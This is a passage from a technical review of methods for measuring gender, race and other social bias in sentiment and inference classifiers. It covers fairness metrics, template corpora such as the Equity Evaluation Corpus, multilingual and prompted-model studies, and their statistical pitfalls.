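| Measure | Family | Version | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive equality difference | Background (all texts) | Group | False positive rate | Absolute difference, summed over groups |
| Counterfactual token fairness gap | Background (original sentence) | Counterfactual | Probability of a label | Absolute difference |
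| Average score difference | Pairwise | Counterfactual | Mean score | Signed difference |
| Perturbation score range | Multi-group | Counterfactual | Probability of a label | Highest minus lowest |

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced the false positive equality difference in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. It is the sum of |FPR − FPRₜ| over all identity terms *t*, where FPR is the false positive rate for the whole test set and FPRₜ is the rate for texts containing *t*. Garg and colleagues calculate the counterfactual token fairness gap from |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)|, the difference in score between a text and a version with a term swapped. They average this over all the swaps they can make in a text and then over all texts. For the average score difference, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment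 Analysis Systems*, subtract the score for a sentence about a man from the score for the same sentence about a woman, then average the results.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, proposed the score range and a similar measure that uses the standard deviation. The two can give very different values on the same data. When they put the names of controversial celebrities into online comments, a sentiment model's scores (from −1 to +1) had an average range of 0.36 to 0.42, depending on where the comments came from, but an average standard deviation of only 0.07 to 0.08. The range depends only on the names with the highest and lowest scores, and it never shrinks as researchers add more names.

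Of the 16 group measures in Czarnowska and colleagues' scheme, 13 use the classifier's final labels, whereas all six counterfactual measures use probabilities. When a group measure and a counterfactual measure disagree, the cause may be the switch from labels to probabilities rather than the different idea of fairness. Many of the formulas assume only two labels. To apply them to more, Czarnowska and colleagues take each label in turn and treat the others as a single alternative, which would also work for the three labels of natural language inference.

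The same formulas can be used to test prompted classifiers. *LangFair* (2025), a software package for testing the fairness of language models, includes group measures for classification. Developers can use them if they know which group each text concerns. If a model returns a label but no probability, researchers can count changed labels, as Chalehchaleh and colleagues did.

### One set of scores, several verdicts

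Suppose a sentiment classifier scores three versions of each of four sentences from 0 to 1, as shown below, and labels a version positive if it scores at least 0.5. The first three sentences are in fact positive, and the last is negative.

| Sentence | "person" | "woman" | "man" | Woman minus man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That ___ was kind to my dog. | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.1 |
| I had a nice chat with that ___. | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.1 |
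| I adore that ___. | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | +0.1 |
| That ___ ruined my holiday. | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.1 |

Different measures give these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score difference, woman minus man | 0 |
| Mean absolute difference between woman and man | 0.10 |
| Counterfactual token fairness gap, starting from "person" | 0.05 |
| Score range over the three versions | 0.10 |
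| Labels that differ between woman and man | 2 of 4 |
| Share labelled positive, woman minus man | 0 |
| Share of positive sentences labelled negative, woman minus man | 0 |

The average score difference is zero because the differences of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel out. The mean absolute difference ignores the signs, so it is 0.1 for the same four differences. Using paired sentences does not prevent the cancellation, because the average of the signed differences always equals the difference between the two groups' average scores, which are both 0.5125 here.

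In this example, the signed average hides two changed labels. An absolute average does not show which group the classifier favours, and it will be above zero for any classifier that reacts to small changes in wording, even if the researcher only swaps one man's name for another. To attribute an absolute gap to gender, a researcher needs to know how much scores change after swaps that keep gender the same.

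The measured gap also depends on the choice of background. In this example, women have no disadvantage on average compared with men. But women and men both score 0.05 lower on average than "person", and the classifier mislabels one of the three positive sentences for each group but none for "person". A researcher who used this neutral wording as the background would therefore find that the classifier penalises any mention of gender.

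Summing over groups changes the result again. The false positive equality difference, with "negative" as the label under study, compares each version's error rate with the overall rate of 2/9. The three gaps are 0.22, 0.11 and 0.11, which add up to 0.44 and average 0.15. If the researcher adds versions with "girl" and "boy", and the classifier again mislabels one positive sentence in three for each, the sum rises to 0.53 but the average falls to 0.11. The same classifier then appears more biased by the sum and less biased by the average.

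Such sums can be hard to interpret, as Dixon and colleagues' own results show. Adding non-toxic training texts that contained identity terms reduced their toxicity classifier's false positive equality difference from 74.13 to 52.94, while its AUC on ordinary held-out comments barely changed (0.960 before, 0.959 after). This is a clear relative improvement, but the size of the remaining gap is uncertain because they used 51 identity terms, and a sum of 51 differences between rates cannot exceed 51. The published totals presumably either add up all ten training runs of each model or express the rates as percentages. The original gap averaged about 15 percentage points per term in the first case and about 1.5 in the second.

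### Comparing many groups

With more than two groups, a researcher has to decide how much weight to give the worst-treated one. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 6%, 6%, 14% and 14% for four groups, and another has 8%, 8%, 8% and 16%, so that both average 10%. The second seems fairer by average distance from 10%, which is 3 points compared with 4 for the first. But its largest distance is 6 points, compared with 4 for the first, and its worst-treated group has a higher error rate.

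Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, express many of these choices with a single formula, the generalised mean. For *n* gaps *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, it is

*M*ₚ = ((*v*₁ᵖ + … + *v*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average. Higher values give more weight to large gaps, and as *p* approaches infinity only the largest gap counts. Han and colleagues don't recommend one value for every purpose, but they ask researchers to explain their choice and to report the number of texts in each group.

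Group sizes matter because chance alone produces differences between small groups. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 10% for each of ten groups, and a researcher tests it on 20 texts per group. Some groups will have no errors and others four or five, and the gap between the best and worst groups will average about 20 percentage points. With 2,000 texts per group, the gap will average about 2 points.

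Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that many common summary measures overstate disparities for this reason. For the variance between groups, they calculate the excess exactly:

expected variance = true variance + (*σ*₁² + … + *σ*ₖ²) / *k*,

where *σ*ᵢ is the standard error of the result for group *i*. Researchers can estimate the last term and subtract it. When Lum and colleagues did this for a classifier trained on census data about income, with a further correction for the way they estimated uncertainty, a disparity that had looked statistically significant no longer was. Leaving small groups out would also reduce the distortion, but it would exclude people whom the classifier may treat badly.

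### The measures applied to RoBERTa

Czarnowska and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. They fine-tuned two RoBERTa classifiers on the SemEval-2018 tweets. One labelled tweets as positive or negative, with 90% accuracy, and the other could also label them as neutral, with 73% accuracy. They tested both on seven attributes: gender, sexual orientation, religion, nationality, race, age and disability. Each attribute had 60 templates, divided equally between positive, neutral and negative, such as "I recently found out that Alex is ___" and "Being ___ makes life really hard." The number of groups ranged from three for age to thirteen for disability.

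The measures showed disparities for most attributes, with disability the most affected and nationality the least. Czarnowska and colleagues saw the measures differ in similar ways in preliminary tests with other models and training data, so those differences were probably not peculiar to RoBERTa.

The measures differed most clearly for "cis", a term for people whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. The false negative equality difference, which tracked how often the two-label model missed positive sentences, showed a prominent disparity. The false positive equality difference, which tracked how often the model labelled other sentences positive, showed none. Both results were correct because the model treated "cis" differently only in positive sentences. A signed measure, which also gives the direction of a disparity, showed that the model rated sentences with "cis" as less positive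 than those about other groups.

Other disagreements between measures came from the arithmetic. Measures that added up gaps without dividing by the number of groups gave much higher values than versions that did divide. Czarnowska and colleagues consider this a serious problem because many later studies relied entirely on two such measures, Dixon and colleagues' equality differences. A measure based on the ratio of two error rates exaggerated the gap between male and female names because both rates were low. An increase from 1 error in 1,000 texts to 2 in 1,000 doubles the rate but adds only one error per 1,000 texts.

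The three-label model gave slightly different probabilities to sentences with male and female names. The differences were usually too small to change a label, so a researcher who looked only at labels could have missed them.

Czarnowska and colleagues advise against calculating every available measure and suggest starting from the question and the likely harm. If the main danger is that a system mistakes praise of a group for criticism, the score should be the share of positive sentences labelled negative. They also recommend using at least one measure based on labels and one based on probabilities, and reporting both whatever the results. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language* (2025), a study of Bengali sentiment models, takes a similar approach. It compares how often each model labels texts about different groups positive, and uses paired scores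 as a second measure when two models have similar rates.

### Statistical significance and size

A significance test estimates the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if that probability, the *p*-value, is below 0.05. A low *p*-value is evidence of a true difference, but it doesn't mean that the difference is large.

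Kiritchenko and Mohammad used a paired *t*-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error:

*t* = *m* / (*s* / √*n*),

where *m* is the average difference, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of pairs. Suppose sentences about women score 0.01 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 44 pairs, *t* is 1.3, which chance could easily produce. With 1,584 pairs, *t* is 8.0, which chance would almost never produce. The gap is 0.01 in both cases.

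Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested for gender bias in 46 systems that predicted the intensity of anger, by comparing their scores for paired sentences about women and men. On all 1,584 pairs, 34 systems showed a significant gender difference, but on the 44 pairs without emotion words, only 3 did. Where a system scored the woman's sentence higher, the average difference was nearly the same on both sets, at 0.023 on the full set and 0.024 on the smaller one. The smaller set gave the test less power to detect differences of that size.

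A system without a significant difference can react more strongly to gender than one with a significant difference. Among the anger systems, 12 showed no significant difference on the full set. When these systems scored the woman's sentence higher, the average difference was 0.042, and when they scored it lower, it was 0.043. For the 21 systems that scored women significantly higher, the averages were much smaller, at 0.019 when the woman's sentence scored higher and 0.014 when it scored lower. The 12 systems' larger differences went in both directions and largely cancelled out. The four-sentence example above has an average difference of exactly zero, so it would never become significant, however many similar sentences a researcher added.

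Czarnowska and colleagues found that the gaps between nationalities were small by every measure, but the *p*-value for the three-label model was about 1 in 70 trillion. Comparing male and female names gave a *p*-value of 0.87 with the two-label model and 0.000003 with the three-label model, so the choice of training labels can determine whether a test finds a significant difference.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the average equality gap, which runs from −0.5 to +0.5. The gap depends on how often a randomly chosen text about one group scores higher than a randomly chosen text from the background, not on how much higher it scores. If every text about women scored 0.801 and every text about men scored 0.800, the gap would be as large as possible, although the scores would differ by only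 0.001.

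## Template tests of sentiment classifiers

Many template tests of sentiment classifiers use or adapt the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote for the SemEval-2018 competition. A typical pair of sentences is "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "my dad".

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad generated 8,640 short English sentences from eleven templates, each with a gap for a person. Seven templates also have a gap for an emotion word, as in "I made ___ feel ___", and the other four are neutral, such as "I saw ___ in the market." The gap for the person has 60 possible fillers. Forty are first names, ten each for African American women (such as Latoya), African American men (Jamel), European American women (Katie) and European American men (Josh). The other twenty form ten pairs, such as "my sister" and "my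 brother". Each emotional template takes 20 emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. That makes 7 × 20 × 60 = 8,400 emotional sentences and 4 × 60 = 240 neutral ones.

Fifty teams entered 219 submissions for five tasks. Four tasks were to predict the intensity of one emotion in a tweet (anger, fear, joy or sadness) on a scale from 0 to 1. The fifth was to predict valence, which is how positive the tweet is. Teams ran the same system on ordinary tweets and on a second test set, without knowing its origin. They learned only after the competition that the second set tested for bias, so they had no chance to adjust their systems to it.

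The corpus has no correct scores, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad checked only whether a system's scores stayed the same when the person in the sentence changed. Seven templates take 20 emotion words each and four neutral templates take none, which makes 144 combinations. For gender, they compared the scores for each of ten pairs of phrases, and the average score for all the women's names with the average for all the men's. These eleven comparisons per combination add up to 1,584 per submission. For race, they compared only the average scores for the 20 African American and the 20 European American names, once per combination, which makes 144 comparisons per submission.

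Kiritchenko and Mohammad then ran a paired *t*-test for gender and another for race on each submission, 438 tests in all. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 22 of these would have come out significant even if no system had treated the groups differently. To prevent this, they divided the threshold by 438, a method known as the Bonferroni correction.

### Results for gender and race

Even with this strict threshold, 167 of the 219 submissions consistently gave one gender higher scores, and 186 consistently gave one race higher scores. The share of submissions that favored one gender was about 75% on the four emotion tasks and 86% on valence. The table shows how many submissions gave significantly higher scores to each group.

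| Task | Women higher | Men higher | No significant gender difference | African American names higher | European American names higher | No significant race difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most submissions predicted more anger, fear and sadness for African American names, and more joy and a more positive sentiment for European American ones. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that this matches a stereotype linking African Americans with negative emotions. The results for gender were more mixed. Submissions more often gave women the higher score for anger, joy and valence, and gave men the higher score for fear.

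Most of the differences were small. Among submissions with a significant gender difference, the average gap in either direction was at most 0.03, or 3% of the scale. The largest gap for any pair of sentences was 0.34. The race gaps were smaller. In the 29 submissions that favoured European American names on valence, the average gap was 0.011 across the comparisons where those names scored higher.

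The race and gender gaps are not directly comparable, however. Each race comparison averages over 20 names per group, so the effects of individual names partly cancel out, whereas most of the gender comparisons pit one phrase against another. Replacing Katie with Lakisha in one sentence could change its score by much more than 0.011.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also ran a simple baseline system that had learned only from the individual words in the training tweets. Its scores hardly changed with the race associated with the name, and the tiny differences were mostly the reverse of those in the other systems, with higher anger, fear and sadness scores for European American names. The training tweets alone therefore do not explain the common pattern. Many teams had added sentiment dictionaries or word representations learned from other text, which are plausible sources, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad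 had too little information about the systems to trace the cause.

### Accuracy and bias in the same systems

Because every system also scored ordinary tweets, Kiritchenko and Mohammad could compare bias with accuracy. The organisers ranked submissions by how closely their scores for the tweets correlated with human scores. For each submission, Kiritchenko and Mohammad also measured the spread of the gender gaps, which is the distance between the largest gap in favour of women and the largest in favour of men. The spread was as wide as 0.57. The top 10 or 15 submissions on a task often had a narrower spread than those in the middle and lower ranks, but so did some of the worst. An inaccurate system can have a narrow spread if, for example, it gives every sentence nearly the same score.

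Most submissions with no significant gender difference ranked poorly on the tweets. A likely reason is that erratic scores make a consistent difference harder to detect. Suppose two systems score women's sentences 0.004 higher on average. In the first, the differences between paired sentences have a standard deviation of 0.02, so with 1,584 pairs *t* is about 8. In the second, the standard deviation is 0.06 and *t* is about 2.7. After the correction, *t* has to exceed about 3.9 to be significant, so the second system passes the test even though changing the gender typically moves its scores three times as far.

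The competition results fit this explanation on the emotion tasks. On fear, joy and sadness, as on anger, submissions without a significant difference had large gaps in both directions, averaging 0.040 to 0.049, roughly twice the average for all submissions. The pattern was much weaker on valence, where the five submissions without a significant difference had average gaps of 0.020 and 0.018, about the same as the other submissions.

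Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that gender bias was even more common among the best systems than among the rest, but the evidence is thin. Submissions without a significant gender difference made up 24% of all submissions and held five of the 25 top-five places across the five tasks (20%), three of them on the anger task. For race, the corresponding figures are 15% of submissions and 8% of top-five places. A developer who picked a highly ranked system would probably have got smaller gaps, but the system would still have been likely to favour one group consistently.

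An accurate classifier can also have much larger gaps than these. *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, the documentation for a small sentiment classifier on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that the classifier labels 91.3% of the SST-2 development set correctly. But when its maintainers filled in the template "This film was filmed in ___", the probability of a positive label was 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan. People downloaded the classifier about 3.7 million times in one month of 2023, according to *Annals of AI bias* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log.

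The linguist Mark Liberman found that the classifier rated a suggestion to go out for barbecue as 98% negative and "Let's go eat dogs" as 97% positive. Like other models trained on SST-2, it has no neutral label, and it evidently gives extreme scores to many plain sentences. The gap between its scores for France and Afghanistan is real, but comparing two countries isn't enough to tell whether the model is biased against poorer or Muslim countries or just scores place names erratically.

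### Templates in other languages

*Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) adapted the templates to Japanese, Chinese, German and Spanish with the help of native speakers. Word-for-word translation would not have worked. In Spanish, for example, a person "is" some emotions and "has" others, and adjectives change with gender. Each language has between 3,200 and 4,928 gender pairs, and all but Chinese also have between 2,004 and 6,360 pairs for race or immigration.

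Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon reviews to rate each text from one (very negative) to five (very positive). They compared a simple model based on word counts with BERT models pretrained on large amounts of text in the same language. The word-count models were the most biased in every language, for both gender and race, and the gender bias was often against men.

The two kinds of model also failed differently. When a German sentence mentioned a member of a minority instead of an unmarked person, the word-count model tended to switch from very positive to very negative. The German BERT model made milder changes, such as from neutral to negative, and some in the opposite direction. An average gap can obscure this difference. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.12 could mean that 12 texts in 100 lose one point, or that 3 in 100 fall from the top score to the bottom.

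English models tended to show less bias than the others. The comparison is fairly direct for gender, but the race tests used different signals across languages. The English and Spanish sets compare first names. The German set replaces "him" with a phrase such as "the Turkish man", and the Japanese set replaces "that person" with a phrase such as "that Korean person". Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left the majority group unnamed because people rarely mention it, so "the German man" would sound unnatural. As a result, the German and Japanese gaps may partly reflect the effect of mentioning any nationality.

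Developers who lack training data in one language often use data from another. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, tested this method with the same templates. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on about two million English reviews and applied it directly to the other languages. It was at least as biased as models trained in a single language, and sometimes far more biased. Most of the increase came from the multilingual model, but the English reviews had the larger effect on gender bias in Chinese and bias against immigrants in Spanish.

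They also found that bias varied substantially between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, while performance on reviews stayed stable. To deal with this, they combined five runs by majority vote.

### Combinations of race and gender

A system might treat Black women differently in a way that separate tests for race and gender would miss. *Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (Câmara, Taneja and colleagues, 2022) tested for such effects with the original corpus and four new versions of it. Two versions compare Latino and Anglo names, in English and in Spanish, and two compare Arab and Anglo names, in English and in Arabic. Each has between 8,040 and 8,640 sentences.

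They analysed the scores with the formula

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*X*₁ + *β*₂*X*₂ + *β*₃*X*₁*X*₂,

where *Y* is the predicted intensity of an emotion, *X*₁ is 1 if the person belongs to the ethnic minority and 0 otherwise, and *X*₂ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The last coefficient, *β*₃, measures how far the score for a minority woman differs from what the separate effects of ethnicity and gender would add up to.

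Câmara and colleagues used this to check for the stereotype of the angry Black woman. In all three of the transformer models they tested (BERT and two multilingual models), *β*₃ for anger was negative, and they concluded that the models showed the opposite of the stereotype. But *β*₃ is only one part of the effect. Adding up the coefficients gives these differences from white men:

| Model | White women | Black men | Black women |
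|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.021 | +0.008 | −0.041 |
| Multilingual BERT | +0.018 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | +0.003 | −0.001 | −0.002 |

Only BERT clearly predicted less anger for Black women than for everyone else. Multilingual BERT predicted more anger for Black women than for white men, and about as much as for white women. Its *β*₃ was negative because the combined effect of race and gender was less than the sum of their separate effects. Câmara and colleagues acknowledge that the other coefficients may have absorbed some of the bias against Black women.

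The effect of ethnicity also depended on the language. The English BERT model predicted more anger and fear for Arab names than for Anglo ones, while the Arabic model predicted less of both. Both models predicted more sadness for Arab names. All five Arabic systems predicted less anger in sentences about women than in sentences about men.

These results are weak evidence about classifiers that people would use. Câmara and colleagues kept the language models fixed and trained only a small network on top of them, because they wanted to study bias in the original models and feared overfitting the small training set. As a result, the correlation between the systems' scores and human scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.64. They also tested 300 coefficients without correcting for the number of tests, so about 15 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

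### Prompted models

*No LLM is Free From Bias* (Kumar, Urlana and colleagues, 2025) gave the Equity Evaluation Corpus to four small language models and asked them to rate the intensity of the emotion from 1 to 100. Phi-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored sentences about women higher than sentences about men for all four emotions, by 0.06 to 3.33 points. TinyLlama, the smallest model, scored sentences about men higher for anger, fear and sadness.

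The models differed in which racial group's names they scored higher. For every emotion, Phi-3.5 gave higher scores to African American names and Mistral gave higher scores to European American names. Llama scored African American names higher for anger and fear, and European American names higher for joy and sadness. In contrast, most of the 2018 submissions scored the same group higher on any given emotion.

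Many of these differences could be due to chance, because Kumar and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes their answers partly random and did not test for statistical significance. TinyLlama's anger scores were 4.3 points lower for African American names, but most of this gap came from the word "displeasing", for which the average was 44 for African American names and 80 for the other names. Without that word, the gap shrinks to 0.75 points.

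A much larger experiment used newer models and longer texts. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 211 short biographical passages with a gap for a first name. Nineteen models, including GPT-5, answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, such as whether they were aggressive or self-disciplined. The questions are about character rather than sentiment, but the procedure is the same as in a template test. Törnberg collected about 4 million answers and compared white names with Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab ones.

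Most gaps were small, but many went in the same direction in nearly every model. Eighteen of the 19 models labeled people with Black names aggressive more often, by an average of 12 extra "yes" answers per 1,000. Only one of these differences was significant by itself. The gap was wider for self-discipline, where people with Black names got 60 fewer "yes" answers per 1,000 and the difference was significant in seven models. The direction reversed for hiring, where all 19 models labeled people with Black or Arab names hireable more often than people with white names. Törnberg suggests this may be an overcorrection from training against a well-known form of bias.

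Such agreement would be very unlikely if each model's direction were random, but the models are not independent. Eight of them come from OpenAI, and all 19 were tested on the same names and passages, so a peculiarity of the names could shift every model in the same direction. Across all models, questions and groups, 116 of 2,964 differences were significant after correction.

Törnberg argues that researchers who check a model's labels against a small sample of human labels are unlikely to notice these effects. A gap of 12 answers per 1,000 would change only two or three labels in a sample of 200, far fewer than a model's ordinary errors.

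### What the change of one word can show

The two sentences in a template pair differ only in the person they mention. If a classifier always gives the same score to the same text, any difference between the two scores must come from the changed words. Ordinary text cannot provide this evidence, because reviews that mention women may also differ from other reviews in topic or tone.

The changed words can signal more than the group. First names also suggest age and social class, and some are rarer than others in training data. Swapping "my wife" for "my husband" may also change the reader's guess about the writer's gender. Using ten names per group reduces the influence of any single name, but not of traits that most of the ten share. Explicit labels can also distort results, as Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found for text marked "White" in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect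 Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*.

A gap between two groups also does not show which score is wrong. If a classifier gives "This woman feels angry" 0.70 and "This man feels angry" 0.67, it may be overrating the first, underrating the second or both. One remedy is to add a version that does not specify gender. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) did this by prompting six models to pick emotions for captions about a woman, a man or a person of undefined gender.

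A template test also cannot show how often an effect occurs in real use. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that template sentences give researchers precise control but little of the variety of natural language. The average gap also depends on the mix of templates. About 97% of the sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus contain an emotion word, a proportion that few real collections of text would match. In the valence task, the average gap where sentences about women scored higher was 0.020 on the whole corpus but 0.025 on the neutral sentences, so a larger share of neutral sentences would have raised it. Longer texts could widen the gap, because they may mention gender several times, or narrow it, because they contain more evidence of the writer's opinion.

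The number of reviews a bias affects depends on two percentages that can't be calculated from the corpus. For example, if a company classifies 100,000 reviews a month, 2% of them name a member of staff, and changing the name's apparent race would change the label of 3% of those, the bias would affect 60 reviews a month.

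## Template tests of inference classifiers

A template test of a sentiment classifier usually cannot show which of two scores is wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem with inference classifiers by writing sentence pairs whose correct label is neutral. Any other label is then an error that may reveal a stereotype.

### Pairs whose correct label is neutral

Suppose the premise is "The driver owns a cabinet" and the hypothesis is either "The man owns a cabinet" or "The woman owns a cabinet." The driver could be a man or a woman, so the premise does not entail or contradict either hypothesis. A classifier that associates driving with men will tend to predict entailment for the first hypothesis and contradiction for the second.

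Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, gave both pairs to a classifier trained on SNLI. It returned these probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man owns a cabinet. | 0.497 | 0.238 | 0.264 |
| The woman owns a cabinet. | 0.040 | 0.306 | 0.654 |

Both labels are wrong and fit the stereotype. The contrast between the two rows is stronger evidence of gender bias than either error alone. A classifier that predicted entailment for both pairs would also make two errors, but those errors would not depend on gender.

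Dev and colleagues generated more than two million pairs like these from one template, "The [subject] [verb] a [object]." The subject of the premise is one of 164 occupations, and the subject of the hypothesis is "man", "woman", "guy", "girl", "gentleman" or "lady". Both sentences in a pair have the same verb and object, chosen from 27 verbs and 184 objects. The researchers left out occupations such as "nun" and "salesman", which already specify a gender.

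They used three measures of neutrality. If *n*ᵢ is the probability of the neutral label for pair *i*, then:

- net neutral is the average of *n*ᵢ over all pairs;
- fraction neutral is the share of pairs for which neutral is the most probable label;
- the threshold measure is the share of pairs for which *n*ᵢ is above a cut-off, either 0.5 or 0.7.

A perfect classifier would score 1 on every measure. For the two driver pairs, net neutral is (0.238 + 0.306) / 2 = 0.272, and the other measures are zero.

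The researchers tested classifiers built on GloVe, which represents each word as a fixed set of numbers, and on ELMo and BERT, which adjust the numbers to the surrounding sentence.

| Measure | GloVe | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutral | 0.387 | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Fraction neutral | 0.394 | 0.391 | 0.397 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0.324 | 0.303 | 0.374 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 0.114 | 0.063 | 0.209 |

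The BERT classifier labelled only 39.7% of the pairs neutral, although its accuracy on the SNLI test set was about 90%. Some of the GloVe classifier's errors were extreme. For example, it gave a probability of 0.98 that "The nurse can afford a wagon" entails "The lady can afford a wagon."

For nationality and religion, the premise describes a person with an adjective such as "evil" or "smart", and the hypothesis replaces that adjective with a word for a national or religious group. The GloVe classifier labelled about 76% of these pairs neutral. In one of its worst errors, it gave a probability of 0.97 that "The dishonest person swapped a cap" entails "The Muslim person swapped a cap." Dev and colleagues warn against comparing the 76% with the result for gender, because the word lists are so different.

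### Stereotype or ordinary error

Many of these errors could have nothing to do with stereotypes. Dev and colleagues reply that the classifiers make far fewer errors on SNLI's own test set, but this is weak evidence because sentences about nurses who can afford wagons are unlike SNLI's photo captions, and a classifier can fail on unfamiliar sentences for many reasons. For example, the premise and hypothesis in each pair differ by only one or two words, and inference models tend to predict entailment when two sentences share most of their words. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) still found this tendency in GPT-5.1.

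Dev and colleagues found better evidence by removing gender information from the word representations. They did this by deleting the direction that separates "he" from "she". The share of neutral labels, which are the correct ones, rose from 39.4% to 51.9% for GloVe. For BERT, it rose from 39.7% to 52.6% when they deleted the direction in both training and testing. Gender information therefore seems to cause some of the errors, but nearly half the labels were still wrong after the deletion.

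As a control, they deleted random directions. This hardly changed the result for GloVe (40.5%), but it lowered BERT's share of neutral labels to 29.6%, so a change unrelated to gender can evidently move the measure by ten percentage points. The remaining errors could come from the word representations or from SNLI, whose sentences contain stereotypes. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) also found stereotypes in versions of SNLI written by language models.

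Another weakness of a test with only neutral pairs is that a classifier can pass by always answering "neutral". Dev's dissertation, *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020), therefore added pairs with other correct labels. For instance, a sentence about a grandmother entails the same sentence about a woman. A classifier that had lost all information about gender would fail on these pairs. Other researchers have checked whether the results hold when the template is reworded, for example from active to passive voice.

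### Occupations in existing sentences

Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2021), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference*, took their premises from existing inference datasets. They chose 38 occupations and used US employment figures to guide an even split into a female list and a male list. They looked for short sentences that mention one of these occupations but contain no names or gendered words, such as "A nurse is sitting on a bench in the park." If an occupation had too few sentences, they took one about another occupation and substituted the one they needed. They paired each premise with two hypotheses, "This text talks about a female occupation" and "This text talks about a male occupation", or close variants of these.

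They fine-tuned three models on SNLI and on MultiNLI, ignored the neutral label, and compared only the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. The table shows results for premises from the same dataset as the training data. "Same label" is the share of premises for which both hypotheses got the same label. "Average gap" is the mean absolute difference between the two hypotheses' probabilities of entailment. "Stereotype favoured" is how often the hypothesis that fits the stereotype had the higher probability.

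| Training data | Model | Held-out accuracy | Same label | Average gap (points) | Stereotype favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 90.5% | 51.0% | 43.0 | 70.1% |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 91.4% | 72.1% | 27.2 | 77.8% |
| SNLI | BART | 91.3% | 61.2% | 34.9 | 74.0% |
| MultiNLI | BERT | 83.7% | 71.9% | 24.1 | 69.8% |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa | 87.6% | 64.4% | 21.9 | 65.1% |
| MultiNLI | BART | 85.6% | 85.6% | 16.3 | 66.8% |

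The three SNLI models have nearly the same held-out accuracy, but the share of premises with the same label ranges from 51% to 72%. Among the MultiNLI models, the most accurate one changed its label most often. Which model is most biased also depends on the measure. On SNLI, BERT has the largest average gap, but RoBERTa's predictions favour the stereotype most often.

Ignoring the neutral label can make a gap look much larger than it is. Suppose a classifier assigns a 97% probability to neutral for both the female and the male hypothesis. For the female one, it assigns 2% to entailment and 1% to contradiction, and for the male one the reverse. If the neutral label is dropped and the other two are rescaled to sum to 100%, the probabilities of entailment become 67% and 33%, a gap of 33 points, even though the classifier would have labelled both hypotheses correctly.

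The correct label is also open to dispute. "A female occupation" can mean one in which most workers are women. On that reading, a text about a nurse is about a female occupation, and a prediction of entailment may simply reflect employment figures.

The results for the two lists of occupations suggest that job stereotypes explain only part of the bias. BERT trained on SNLI gave the male hypothesis the higher probability of entailment for 98% of premises about occupations on the male list, but also for most (63%) of those about occupations on the female list. The corresponding figures for RoBERTa trained on SNLI were 83% and 29%, which is closer to what stereotypes alone would produce.

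Markedness, the habit of naming a group only when it is not the assumed default, as in "female CEO" beside plain "CEO", would predict a general preference for "male". *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021) describes how a model can lean towards entailment when a premise about a "person" is followed by a hypothesis about a man, but towards neutral when the hypothesis is about a woman. Part of the gap in the driver example may have the same cause. To separate this general preference from a stereotype about drivers, a researcher can replace "driver" with "person" or "nurse" and measure how much of the gap remains.

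Sharma and colleagues also tried two other wordings of the hypothesis. One quoted the whole premise, as in "'Accountants are coming' mentions a male profession". With this wording, the models favoured the stereotype 49% to 54% of the time on premises from the training datasets, which is close to chance. The average gap was still 12 to 23 points, so the models still reacted to gender, but no longer consistently in the stereotyped direction.

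### Counting only the stereotyped errors

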